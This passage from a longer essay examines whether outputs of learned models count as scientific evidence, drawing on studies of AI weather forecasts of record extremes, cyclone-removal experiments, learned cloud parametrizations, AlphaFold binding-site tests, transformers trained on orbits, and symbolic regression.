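Parker offers a starting point for telling new evidence from old. She thinks it is reasonable to call a simulation's result a measurement if measurements of the system determine it almost entirely, but not if guesses determine it, even if the result happens to be right. She sees a continuum between these cases, with no obvious place to draw a line.

Probability theory makes the idea more exact. For a hypothesis H and an output E,

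odds on H after E = odds on H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The output is evidence about H only if the last ratio differs from 1. In the visited sample, the program labelled 204 of the 212 burned fields (96 per cent) and 40 of the 188 unburned fields (21 per cent) as burned. The ratio is about 4.5, so a "burned" label turns even odds into 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82 per cent. The label is evidence of burning because the fire affected the image, and the field visits let us measure how strong that evidence is.

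A model's label for an image is calculated from the image and the training data, so the label and the image shouldn't be counted as two pieces of evidence. People can still learn from the label, unless they already know everything in the image and the training data and can do the calculation themselves.

The practical test is whether the output would probably have been different if the answer to the question had been different. We can calculate this for the estimate of 21.3 degrees, which would have been 22 if the thermometer had read 23 instead of 22. The estimate for the gap over North Africa depended on earlier weather elsewhere, so it could reveal a vortex that had grown from that weather but not a faulty assumption in the forecast model.

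Whether a model's output can serve as data also depends on the question it is used to answer. AlphaPot's restored rim is fair evidence of what one broken pot looked like if the pot came from the same tradition as the training collection. But it is no evidence about whether the village had its own style of rim, because AlphaPot would have drawn a flared rim either way. Similarly, in 2022 Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters gave AlphaFold 2 the sequences of proteins with single mutations that experiments had shown to disrupt their structure, and it predicted almost the same shapes as for the normal proteins. A predicted structure may therefore be good evidence of how a normal protein folds, but very little evidence of whether a patient's mutation stops it from folding.

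## Do learned models still work outside the data they were trained on?

AlphaFold 2 predicted almost normal shapes for damaged proteins, perhaps because nearly all its training examples were proteins that fold. Other learned models may also fail on cases unlike their training data. Developers can check a learned model only where they have data, whereas people expect a scientific law to hold even in conditions that nobody has observed.

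Suppose that on a hot day the ground passes 300 watts of heat per square metre to the air for six hours, and the heat spreads through the lowest 1,500 metres. The air above each square metre weighs about 1,650 kg, so by conservation of energy it warms by 3.9 degrees. The calculation is the same whether the air started at 20 degrees or 35, even if the temperature passes the local record. A learned model contains no such equation. Training may have produced something equivalent, but developers can't find out by testing the model on cases like its training examples, as the pendulum curve fitted to small swings showed.

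In practice, physics-based and learned forecasting programs differ less than this suggests. Physics-based models also contain parametrizations, whose constants modellers adjusted to match past weather, and a learned model may have captured a regularity that holds beyond its training data. Weather is a good subject for testing whether it has, because forecasters check their predictions every day and record-breaking weather is always occurring somewhere.

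### Two ways to make a forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produces ERA5, also runs the leading physics-based forecast. The high-resolution version, HRES, divides the atmosphere into boxes about 9 km across and 137 layers deep. The program starts from the state supplied by data assimilation, uses the equations of air flow and a set of parametrizations to calculate how each box changes over a few minutes, and repeats this until the forecast reaches ten days ahead. Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so the centre also runs an *ensemble* of 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. If ten of them exceed 38 degrees, the forecast probability of exceeding that temperature is 20 per cent.

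GraphCast, which DeepMind published in 2023, forecasts the weather with a neural network instead of solving physical equations. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, with 227 numbers for each of about a million points on the globe, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction as input for the next step, and 40 steps make a ten-day forecast. DeepMind trained it to reduce the squared error on ERA5 records from 1979 onward. Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, and FuXi, from Fudan University, work in much the same way. A forecast takes minutes on a single graphics processor.

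These networks still depend on physics. ERA5 is partly the output of an older version of the centre's physics-based model, and the starting state of each forecast usually comes from data assimilation, though a few newer systems start directly from observations. A network trained on ERA5 tends to reproduce its errors, just as a force model reproduces errors in the calculations it was trained on.

### The records of 2018 and 2020

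By 2023 the learned models were beating HRES on average. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues asked whether the models also beat it in weather more extreme than any in their training data. They defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. Counting every grid point and time separately, they found 162,751 heat records over land, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020.

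Over all days, the learned models mostly did better than HRES. For record heat, cold and wind, HRES did better at nearly every lead time, with the biggest advantage in forecasts for the next few days. The learned models predicted too few records, and the more an event exceeded the old record, the more they underestimated how extreme it was. The results for 2018 were similar. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks behaved as if they had an "implicit (soft) cap" near the most extreme local value in their training data, while HRES could predict more extreme values because it uses the laws of physics. They expected learned ensembles to have the same problem, because those are trained on the same data.

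### What squared error does to a forecast

Critics replied that the comparison was unfair. Suppose that tomorrow will reach 30 degrees if cloud arrives and 40 if it doesn't, that both are equally likely, and that the local record is 38. A forecast of f degrees has an average squared error of

½(f − 30)² + ½(f − 40)²

Suppose a day is equally likely to reach 30 or 40 degrees, and 40 would be a record. The average squared error is 50 for a forecast of 30 or 40 but only 25 for a forecast of 35. A network trained to minimise squared error therefore tends to forecast 35, which is the correct average but a temperature that won't occur. It would never forecast a record on such days, although half of them would set one. A single run of a physics-based model gives either 30 or 40, so it forecasts records about as often as they happen.

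Judging forecasts only on days that turned out to be extreme causes a second problem, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Somebody who forecast 40 every day would make no errors on the days that reached 40. Selecting extreme days can also produce the growing shortfall that Zhang's group took as a sign of a cap. Suppose temperatures vary around a forecast of 35 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The days that pass 37 average 38.1, so the forecast falls 3.1 degrees short, and the days that pass 39 average 39.7, so it falls 4.7 short. The forecast is the best possible estimate of the average, yet it looks worse as the threshold rises.

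Zhang's group knew about the dilemma, so they added tests that count false alarms and compared days on which both forecasts exceeded the record. HRES still did better. Averaging explains why the networks forecast too few records, but it doesn't explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records that occurred. On the days that reach 40, a physics-based run that lands on 30 or 40 by chance also averages 35, but its typical error is 7.1 degrees (the square root of the average of 0 and 100), compared with 5 for the network.

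The choice of reference data explains part of the difference. Following common practice, the main comparison scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against its own starting states, which were slightly milder on the days that ERA5 counted as heat or cold records. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid with the same reference for every model. On heat and cold records two days ahead, all three learned models beat HRES when scored against ERA5 but lost to it when scored against HRES's starting states. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The 2020 data are therefore fairly good evidence that the learned models underestimated extreme winds, but the ranking for temperature depends on the reference.

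In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (June 2026) tried another remedy. Extending a method by Tilmann Gneiting and his co-workers, they translated every model's forecasts into probabilities before scoring them. For example, a model might forecast 34 degrees before every day that reaches 40, and 33 before every day that reaches 30. Its forecasts would be badly wrong, but anyone who knew the pattern could use them to forecast perfectly. For each place and lead time, the method finds the probabilities that best fit about 700 forecasts from 2020 and their outcomes, provided that a higher forecast never implies cooler weather. GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative models in most settings, even for record-breaking thresholds.

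The translation was fitted to the same 2020 weather it was scored on, so the fitting data already included the record temperatures. The result shows that the learned forecasts gave useful warning of unusual weather, but it can't show that a network would produce temperatures beyond those in its training data.

### Comparing ensembles

A fairer test is to compare ensembles with ensembles. Developers have several ways to stop a network from averaging, and one is to change the error measure used in training to

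score = average gap between members and outcome − ½ × average gap between pairs of members

Lower scores are better. On the day that could reach 30 or 40, an ensemble with every member at 35 scores 5 − 0 = 5. A large ensemble with half its members at 30 and half at 40 is also off by 5 on average. But two of its members differ by 5 on average, and the score subtracts half of that, giving 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. The network therefore scores best when its members spread over the real possibilities. Google's WeatherNext 2 uses this measure. DeepMind's GenCast, whose operational version is called WeatherGen, instead starts from random noise and refines it into one possible state of the atmosphere, so different noise gives a different forecast.

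In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (October 2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues compared both systems with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. They used forecasts of temperature over land for every day of 2022, made 12 hours to five days ahead, and checked them against the centre's own starting states. They counted a temperature as a heat record if it exceeded the ERA5 maximum for that place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017. They also tested a corrected version of the physics-based ensemble, because most weather services make such corrections. A formula fitted to the forecast errors of 2018 and 2019 adjusted the ensemble's average and spread.

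One of their measures was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if a record occurs, 0 if not). For the day that could reach 30 or 40, an ensemble that gives a record a 50 per cent probability always scores 0.25. A flat forecast of 35, which gives a record zero probability, averages 0.5, as does a single run that lands on 30 or 40 at random.

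| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every member | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | 39–45% | – |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

One of the physics-based ensemble's misses was the London heatwave of July 2022. Both 36 and 12 hours ahead, every member forecast a lower temperature than the one observed on 19 July, while WeatherGen gave a substantial probability to temperatures close to the observed value.

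This is strong evidence against the claim that learned forecasts of record heat are worse, but weaker evidence about extrapolation from laws. The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the learned ones. Many of the original misses therefore came from ensemble members that were too cool and too alike, a problem that a simple statistical adjustment can fix. Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

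The study also covers only one year and one variable, temperature, which varies more smoothly than wind or rain. The results also depend on the reference data. ERA5 had 622,799 record cases in 2022 and the centre's starting states had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. With ERA5 as the reference, the learned models lost much of their lead, and at some hours the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score. Wessel's group therefore compared the forecasts with thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. Between 50 and 52 per cent of station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based one. The learned models still did better, but all the ensembles missed at least half the records, partly because a forecast for a grid box can't capture every local peak.

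Some of these "records" may also not have been new to the networks. Van Velthoven and colleagues report that the version of WeatherNext 2 that produced the archived forecasts for 2022 was trained on data through 2021, so its training data may have included values from 2018 to 2021 that equalled the later records. Their own study counted as records only values beyond everything from 1979 to 2021. In forecasts of heat records two days ahead, four learned ensembles again beat the physics-based one, by 18 to 34 per cent on a score that covers both the probability and the size of a record. For temperatures that exceeded the record by twice the typical year-to-year variation in the local monthly maximum, the margin was 55 to 62 per cent.

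But only 28 cases were that extreme, and much of the gain came from fewer false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times too often. Wessel's group, using a different reference, had found that it predicted too few records. For wind, one learned ensemble stayed ahead of the physics-based ensemble throughout, two lost their lead at longer range for the most extreme winds, and a small version of GenCast was worse from the start.

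### New to the place or new to the model?

London had never recorded 40°C before 2022, but ERA5 contains many afternoons that hot in Spain and the Sahara. A global network uses the same parameters everywhere, so it may not need to extrapolate to predict a local record.

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. In ERA5, 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours over a square 100 km wide around the city. The most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS, the European Centre's learned model, both forecast more than 50 mm. The centre's physics-based model also forecast the storm quite accurately.

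Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a network could manage this. It could work from weaker storms near Dubai (*extrapolation*) or from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere (*translocation*). The training data contained many such storms between 20 and 50 degrees north, with up to 126 mm of rain in 12 hours. To test which of the two GraphCast relied on, they trained it further on data altered so that no storm of this type outside the Dubai area had more than 30 mm of rain. The retrained model still forecast the right pattern of winds and pressure, but its rainfall forecast for Dubai fell to a little over 30 mm.

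This shows convincingly that rain in other regions influenced the forecast for Dubai, but it is less convincing as evidence that the network can't extrapolate. The altered data still contained the strong storms, but with false rainfall values. Given thousands of examples in which very moist storms produce no more than 30 mm, any sensible method would learn not to predict more than that.

### Training without the strongest storms

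An earlier experiment by members of the same group avoided this problem by removing the examples altogether. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) worked with FourCastNet, one of the first learned global weather models. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers deleted every snapshot of the world in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Category 3 and above on the five-point hurricane scale. As a control, they made a second training set of the same size by deleting other snapshots at random. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, which they counted as Category 5.

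The networks in the control group forecast these storms fairly well. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all their forecasts had the storm's pressure falling below 970 hectopascals. The networks trained without strong storms forecast a pressure above 980 throughout the five days. When a forecast started in the middle of an already powerful storm, they predicted that it would weaken towards the strengths in their training data. Their forecasts of ordinary weather and of the storms' paths were about as good as the control group's, so the usual average scores did not reveal the fault.

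Averaging can't explain this failure, because both groups of networks had the same design, error measure and amount of data, and differed only in whether that data included strong storms. This comparison is the clearest evidence that a learned weather model can fail beyond its training data.

Other versions of the experiment show that the networks could learn from storms in another ocean, but only if those storms worked in a similar way to the new ones. When the researchers removed strong storms only from the western Pacific, or only from the North Atlantic, the networks still predicted that storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals, though generally less accurately than with the full data. Strong cyclones outside the tropics did not help. The reduced training set still contained many winter storms with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but these get their energy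 from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released as water vapour condenses. The relation between wind and pressure also differs.

Sun's group also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a law. Around the centre of a tropical cyclone, the inward pull of low pressure nearly balances the outward effects of the wind's curved path and the Earth's rotation:

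g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure, r the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g the acceleration of gravity and f a measure of the Earth's rotation, about 0.00005 per second in the tropics. A wind of 60 metres per second at 50 km from the centre makes the right side 0.075, so Z has to rise by about 7.6 metres per kilometre away from the centre. The storms in ERA5 satisfied this balance, but forecasts from both groups of networks violated it within about 200 km of the centre. A network could therefore forecast strong storms well without having learned this law, and not having learned it doesn't explain why the other group failed.

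In this experiment, Sun's group tested only FourCastNet, an older model that produces a single forecast. They expected newer models to fail in the same way, but testing each one means training it from scratch many times. Newer systems have become better at forecasting cyclones of the kinds in their data. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three learned ensembles on 178 cyclones. For about 90 per cent of the 41 storms that could be scored in 2025, the best of them, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for the storm's position than the physics-based ensemble did. In the newer models, strong winds and low pressures occurred together much as in the reference data. But their peak winds were still too weak, and closer to those in ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds, than to those in the better data used for the last stage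 of training.

Better training examples can reduce that weakness. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which Google's researchers trained on a cyclone database as well as on global weather. It forecasts the strength of storms more accurately than HAFS, a specialised physics-based model with a far finer grid. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have used its predictions since the 2025 season. This is progress on events that are rare in the training data, but it doesn't show how the model would perform if those events were removed.

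StormGen, a recent model described in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026), did generate storms beyond a limit its developers had set on its training data. It produces hourly rainfall maps for southeast Texas from the first hours of a storm. The developers ranked storms by combining duration with peak intensity and withheld the 96 most extreme, including Hurricane Harvey. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and its real peak. But the users had asked StormGen for an extreme storm, and the limit applied to the combination of duration and intensity, so a withheld storm wasn't necessarily longer or more intense than every storm in training. Combining a familiar duration with a familiar intensity is probably easier than forecasting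 a pressure lower than any in the training data.

### Clouds in a warmer climate

Climate models are meant to predict conditions outside the range of past data. Their grid boxes are usually tens of kilometres wide or more, and a thundercloud may be only a few kilometres across, so they need a parametrization for the heat and moisture that clouds carry upwards. Since about 2018, researchers have trained neural networks to serve as this parametrization. Each network takes the temperature and humidity of a column of air and predicts how clouds will heat and dry each layer. The training data usually come from detailed simulations that take too much computation to run for a century.

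According to *Evaluating the prediction of subgrid eddy kinetic energy* (2026), Paul O'Gorman and John Dwyer found in 2018 that their early learned scheme did not work in a warmer climate when trained only on the present one. Stephan Rasp and his colleagues had similar results. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh focused on this problem in her 2021 paper *Can Machines Learn How Clouds Work?* Traditional parametrizations represent processes such as rising air, at least indirectly, while the networks represent none. She blamed the networks' failure to generalize on this lack and argued that it makes climate predictions less reliable.

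Later work suggests that much of the trouble came from the choice of inputs. Saturated air holds about 30 grams of water vapour per cubic metre at 30 degrees and about 37.5 at 34 degrees. If the warmest air in the training climate is 30 degrees, a network that takes the amount of vapour as an input will receive values in a warmer climate that were in none of its examples. Relative humidity, the amount as a percentage of the maximum at that temperature, stays between 0 and about 100 in both climates. In 2024 Tom Beucler and his colleagues replaced humidity and temperature with relative humidity and the buoyancy of a rising parcel of air. Their networks stayed accurate in warmer and colder climates when tested on stored simulations. An accurate network can still go wrong once it runs inside a climate model and its errors feed back.

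This only partly supports Kawamleh. Domain theory mattered, because people who understood clouds devised the remedy. But the network generalized even though it still contains no representation of rising air.

*CERA* (2025) presents a way to find suitable inputs automatically, using examples of a warmer climate's temperatures and humidities but not of what clouds do there. *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (2025) tests both relative humidity as an input and training on a warmer climate. A third approach is to make the program return to the traditional formula when the network's uncertainty is high. Researchers have also tested networks that represent eddies, the swirling currents of the ocean, on regions left out of their training. One still did well, much as FourCastNet did with one ocean's storms. In September 2026, *Learning Prognostic Variables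 for AI Convective Parameterizations via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) still listed poor generalization among the field's major challenges.

Traditional parametrizations can also fail in a warmer climate, because modellers adjusted their constants to the present one. But a scientist can read the formula and see which assumption warming might break.

### Altered binding sites

Chemists can test a model outside its data more directly than meteorologists can, because they can invent a protein. Many drugs work by sitting in a pocket on a protein, where the surrounding amino acids hold them by electrical attraction and close fit. AlphaFold 3 and similar programs predict where such a molecule will sit. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill asked what these programs predict when the pocket is changed so much that nothing physical would hold the molecule there.

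One of their cases was CDK2, a protein that helps control cell division, with ATP, the small molecule that supplies energy in cells. They first replaced the amino acids that touch ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP in place. Then they replaced the same amino acids with phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs still placed ATP in or near the original site in the glycine version. With the pocket filled, the predictions were still heavily biased towards the old position, and some had overlapping atoms.

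Nobody had measured the structures of these altered proteins, so the predictions have to be judged by physical reasoning. That is enough for the filled pocket, because two atoms can't occupy the same place. The case is a little weaker for the glycine version, because ATP might still bind there loosely. The programs also have to place the molecule somewhere, since they have no way to indicate that it doesn't bind, and they were trained on an archive of molecules that did. Even so, a program that had learned how the contacts hold ATP in place should have changed its prediction more when those contacts were removed.

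In another 2025 study with a similar result, Peter Škrinjar and his colleagues tested programs of this kind on experimental structures published after the training data ended. Accuracy fell as the pocket and the molecule became less like those in training. Newer programs, such as Isomorphic Labs' 2026 system, may do better. But a chemist could learn little about whether a mutation would stop a drug from binding by looking at where the 2025 programs placed the drug.

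## Can AI find laws, or only patterns?

The programs that kept placing ATP in an altered binding site had learned where ATP usually sits, but apparently not what holds it there. Johannes Kepler's astronomy had the same gap. In the early seventeenth century he found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and that the square of the length of its year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. With these rules he could predict where the planets would be, but his ideas about what moved them were wrong. Isaac Newton later derived the rules from his laws of motion and a force that weakens with the square of the distance.

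For a circular orbit the derivation is short. To keep a planet of mass m turning at distance r with a year of length T takes a force of 4π²mr/T². Gravity supplies GMm/r², where M is the sun's mass and G is a constant. Setting the two equal gives

r³/T² = GM/4π²

Kepler knew that r³/T², where r is the radius of a planet's orbit and T is its period, is the same for every planet. Newton's derivation showed that this ratio measures the mass at the centre of the orbit. With r in units of Earth's distance from the sun and T in years, the ratio equals that mass in suns. Jupiter's moon Ganymede orbits at 0.00716 Earth distances every 0.0196 years, which gives 0.00096, so Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass. A curve fitted to the planets' paths can't be used to work out Jupiter's mass in this way.

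### A network trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a learned model can go from predicting orbits, as Kepler did, to finding the laws that explain them, as Newton did. They simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and turned each into a sequence of 1,000 positions. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next position from the earlier ones. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers. On solar systems left out of training, its predictions 100 steps ahead had a squared error about a thousand times smaller than that of guessing that the planet stays where it is.

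Next they fine-tuned the network by continuing its training on a small set of examples of a new task, which was to output the force on the planet at each point of its orbit. If learning to predict positions had produced something like Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough, because the force follows from the masses and the distance. Vafa's group supplied 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, and the network's answers for the other points were badly wrong.

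In a larger test they fine-tuned the network on about 9,000 solar systems and asked only for the strength of the force. They made the task easy by including two true values from each test system, so that the network only had to work out how the force changes with distance. A search program then looked for a short formula that reproduced the network's answers. It did this for five random samples and returned five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was

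F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method, which bases each answer on the two most similar examples. From that method's answers, the search recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues say the network behaved as if it had built a different law for each sample. This probably reads too much into the formulas. A program that has to describe scattered errors in a few symbols will return a different odd mixture of sines and cosines each time. The formulas are good evidence that the network's answers followed no simple law, but weak evidence that they followed five different laws.

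### Same state, same answer

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa's group also devised a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to favour some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that without one, no method can do better than another. The probe measures whether a network's inductive bias matches a particular description of the world.

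One of their examples is a counter that moves along a row of five squares, starting at the left. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end on the second square, so they lead to the same state. The researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the network on 100 correctly labelled sequences of moves, and ask it to label other sequences. They repeat this with 100 random labellings and calculate two scores. One measures how consistently sequences that end on the same square get the same answer. The other measures whether sequences that end on different squares get different answers as often as they should. Both are needed because a network that always answered 0 would get a perfect score on the first.

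On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for same squares and 0.68 for different ones, although it had predicted legal moves without error. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory as it reads each move, scored 0.78 and 0.92. For the board game Othello, the transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time, but it scored only 0.70 and 0.62. The same network scored 0.71 and 0.84 without any training on Othello games.

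The Othello networks tended to give the same answer for different boards that allowed the same next moves. This makes sense, since they were trained only to predict legal moves, which doesn't require telling such boards apart. Training still helped with judging which colour had more pieces on the board, where the trained transformer was right 96 per cent of the time and the untrained one 75 per cent.

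For the orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often gave similar answers for planets in very different states and different answers for planets in similar states.

### A network that sees two positions

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed much of the failure on how Vafa's group had encoded the positions. Vafa's group had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and assigned each bin its own random list of numbers at the start of training. The network therefore had to learn from examples that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu's group found that the trained network had learned this only roughly, and that it represented a circular orbit as four blurred clouds. A network can't calculate a force that depends on distance without accurate distances.

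Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simulated orbits with ordinary decimal coordinates. They added noise to the inputs during training, which kept small errors from compounding, and varied how many earlier positions each network received. With 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from a network's internal values almost perfectly, but the force only approximately. With two positions, the reverse was true. They called the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

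A network that receives only two positions of a planet has to allow for gravity's pull to predict the next one well, whereas one that receives 100 can fit an ellipse and continue it. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where GM is also 1, with a time step of 0.2. It was at (0.9801, −0.1987) one step ago and is now at (1, 0). If it carried on in a straight line, it would next reach (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity pulls it towards the sun by its strength times the square of the time step, or 0.04, which gives (0.9799, 0.1987), close to the exact position of (0.9801, 0.1987).

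This reply shows that a transformer can learn the force on a planet, given suitable inputs, but it doesn't overturn the original result. Every sun in Liu's simulations had the same mass, while those in Vafa's ranged from half to five times the mass of ours. Two positions give a planet's speed but not its acceleration, so a network limited to two could not have distinguished a heavy sun from a light one. Liu's group also found the force by searching the network for a quantity they already knew, and they acknowledge that this method can't produce an unknown law. Because the force is the gap between the planet's next position and where straight-line motion would put it, any network that predicts well from two positions must contain it almost by definition.

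Liu's group's most important finding may be that the networks with long histories predicted better, which the group attributes to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Developers usually choose the network with the smallest error, which here would have meant choosing Kepler's description over Newton's.

Vafa's group also trained a transformer on systems of two bodies with similar masses, and the search returned an incorrect force law, m₁/eʳ. They then gave three 2025 language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the path of a planet with ten of its 450 force values filled in and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor, though the test covered only five solar systems and the models were not told that the numbers were forces. But in 2023 a group led by Pablo Lemos recovered the law of gravity from a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. The evidence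 of failure therefore concerns general-purpose networks trained only to predict positions, and neither experiment covers the much larger models of late 2026.

### Searching for short formulas

The program that produced the nonsense laws used *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of data. Ordinary fitting adjusts the constants in a given formula, while symbolic regression also searches for the formula.

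Suppose we already know that a planet's year is some power of its distance, T = rᵏ. Mercury has a distance of 0.387 and a year of 0.241 in Earth units, and Jupiter has 5.203 and 11.86. Dividing one by the other gives

k = ln(11.86/0.241) / ln(5.203/0.387) = 3.896/2.599 = 1.50

which is Kepler's rule. For Saturn, at 9.54, it predicts 29.5 years, which is correct.

Finding a law is harder when its form isn't known in advance. The BACON programs, which Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues developed from the late 1970s, used a few rules of thumb to do this. If two quantities rise together, the program tries their ratio, and if one rises while the other falls, it tries their product. It stops when a column of results is constant.

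| Planet | r | T | r/T | r²/T | r³/T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |

Distance (r) and year (T) rise together, so the program takes their ratio, r/T. The ratio falls as distance rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets r²/T. This product rises as r/T falls, so the program multiplies them and gets r³/T², which is constant to within about 0.2 per cent.

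King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, argues that BACON was valuable more for showing that a machine could carry out part of discovery as a series of explicit steps than for the laws it found. Langley, Simon and their co-authors went further in their 1987 book *Scientific Discovery*, which treated discovery in general as a kind of problem solving. But Georgescu points out in *Science Needs Scientists* that the number of possible paths grew so fast that their programs could handle only modest problems. For example, using three variables, addition and multiplication, there are 216 ways to write a formula with two operations and about three trillion ways to write one with ten.

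Modern programs cope with this by searching selectively. PySR, which Vafa's group used, keeps a population of formulas, makes random changes to them, combines parts of different formulas and favours those that are both accurate and short. Others use known physics, for instance by discarding any formula whose units don't match, since a length can't equal a time. Some newer systems use a language model to generate candidates, which directs the search towards forms that scientists have found useful before. All these programs assume that the law is short when written in the symbols the user has chosen.

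### A new relation in dusty plasma

Newton's law is a convenient test because the answer is already known. In *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) studied a dusty plasma, whose forces physicists knew only roughly. A dusty plasma is an ionized gas with small solid particles floating in it, like the material in parts of Saturn's rings. The researchers floated between 9 and 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre wide, in argon and tracked them in three dimensions with a laser.

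They assumed that each sphere's horizontal acceleration comes from the pushes of the other spheres, a push from the surroundings and a drag proportional to its speed. A separate neural network learned each of these three parts, and all three trained together on the recorded motion. On parts of the recordings kept out of training, the model explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in acceleration.

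Errors in the parts can cancel and leave the total accurate, so the researchers used a check that did not depend on the total. They estimated each sphere's mass in two ways, from the drag network, since drag depends on a sphere's size, and from the forces between the spheres. Two spheres at the same height push each other equally hard, so if one accelerates 2.6 times as much, the other must have 2.6 times its mass. The two sets of masses agreed.

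When the spheres were at different heights, the forces were unequal. At close range the lower sphere could push the upper one about twice as hard as the upper one pushed back. Ions stream downwards past each sphere and gather beneath it, and this cluster of positive charge attracts the negatively charged sphere below. Physicists already knew about this effect, but the model measured it for individual pairs.

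Yu's group fitted a textbook formula for the repulsion between charges in a plasma to the forces the network had learned between spheres at the same height. In the fits, the distance over which the repulsion fades was greater for larger spheres, though theorists usually treat it as a property of the plasma alone. A sphere's charge grew as its mass to a power between 0.30 and 0.80, depending on the gas pressure, whereas the simplest theory gives a power of one third. A sphere with eight times the mass would have twice the charge under that theory, but 5.3 times the charge with an exponent of 0.80.

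These relations are new physics, and a learned model made them measurable. But physicists supplied the equation of motion, decided which quantities each network could use and chose the formula that turned the learned forces into charges. That formula also differed from the learned forces by a small but systematic amount, so nobody has yet written down the exact law.

### What rediscovering Newton tests

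Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, argue that work on programs that rediscover known laws rests on an outdated idea of astronomy as the derivation of fundamental equations. They say progress today depends mostly on new observations that don't fit existing theory. Astronomers who study how galaxies develop, for example, already know the forces involved but don't understand how those forces, acting over billions of years, produced the galaxies we see. Ting and colleagues borrow a distinction from Simon, the co-author of BACON, between well-structured problems, which come with a clear goal and test of success, and ill-structured ones, which somebody has to formulate first. They think AI is good at well-structured problems but that breakthroughs mostly come from ill-structured ones.

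The table of planets supports them. BACON received the two columns of numbers it needed, but an astronomer sees only the directions of lights in the sky and has to work out their distances. Venus never strays more than about 46 degrees from the sun. If it circles the sun inside Earth's orbit, its distance from the sun must be about sin 46°, or 0.72, times Earth's. Kepler could make this calculation only because he had accepted Copernicus's arrangement of the planets, so much of the theoretical work was already done by the time he had the distances.

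The objection is weaker against Vafa's group, who were not trying to do astronomy. They used orbits because the right answer is known, so they could tell that the network had missed it. A test like this is much better at exposing a failure than at showing that a program could find a law nobody knows.

### The no-miracles argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. This is the best-known argument for scientific realism, the view that we should take successful theories as true descriptions of the world, including the parts we can't observe. In *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, Hooker and Hooker (2017) thought machine learning threatened this view because it produces "naked predictions", numbers that come with no account of what exists.

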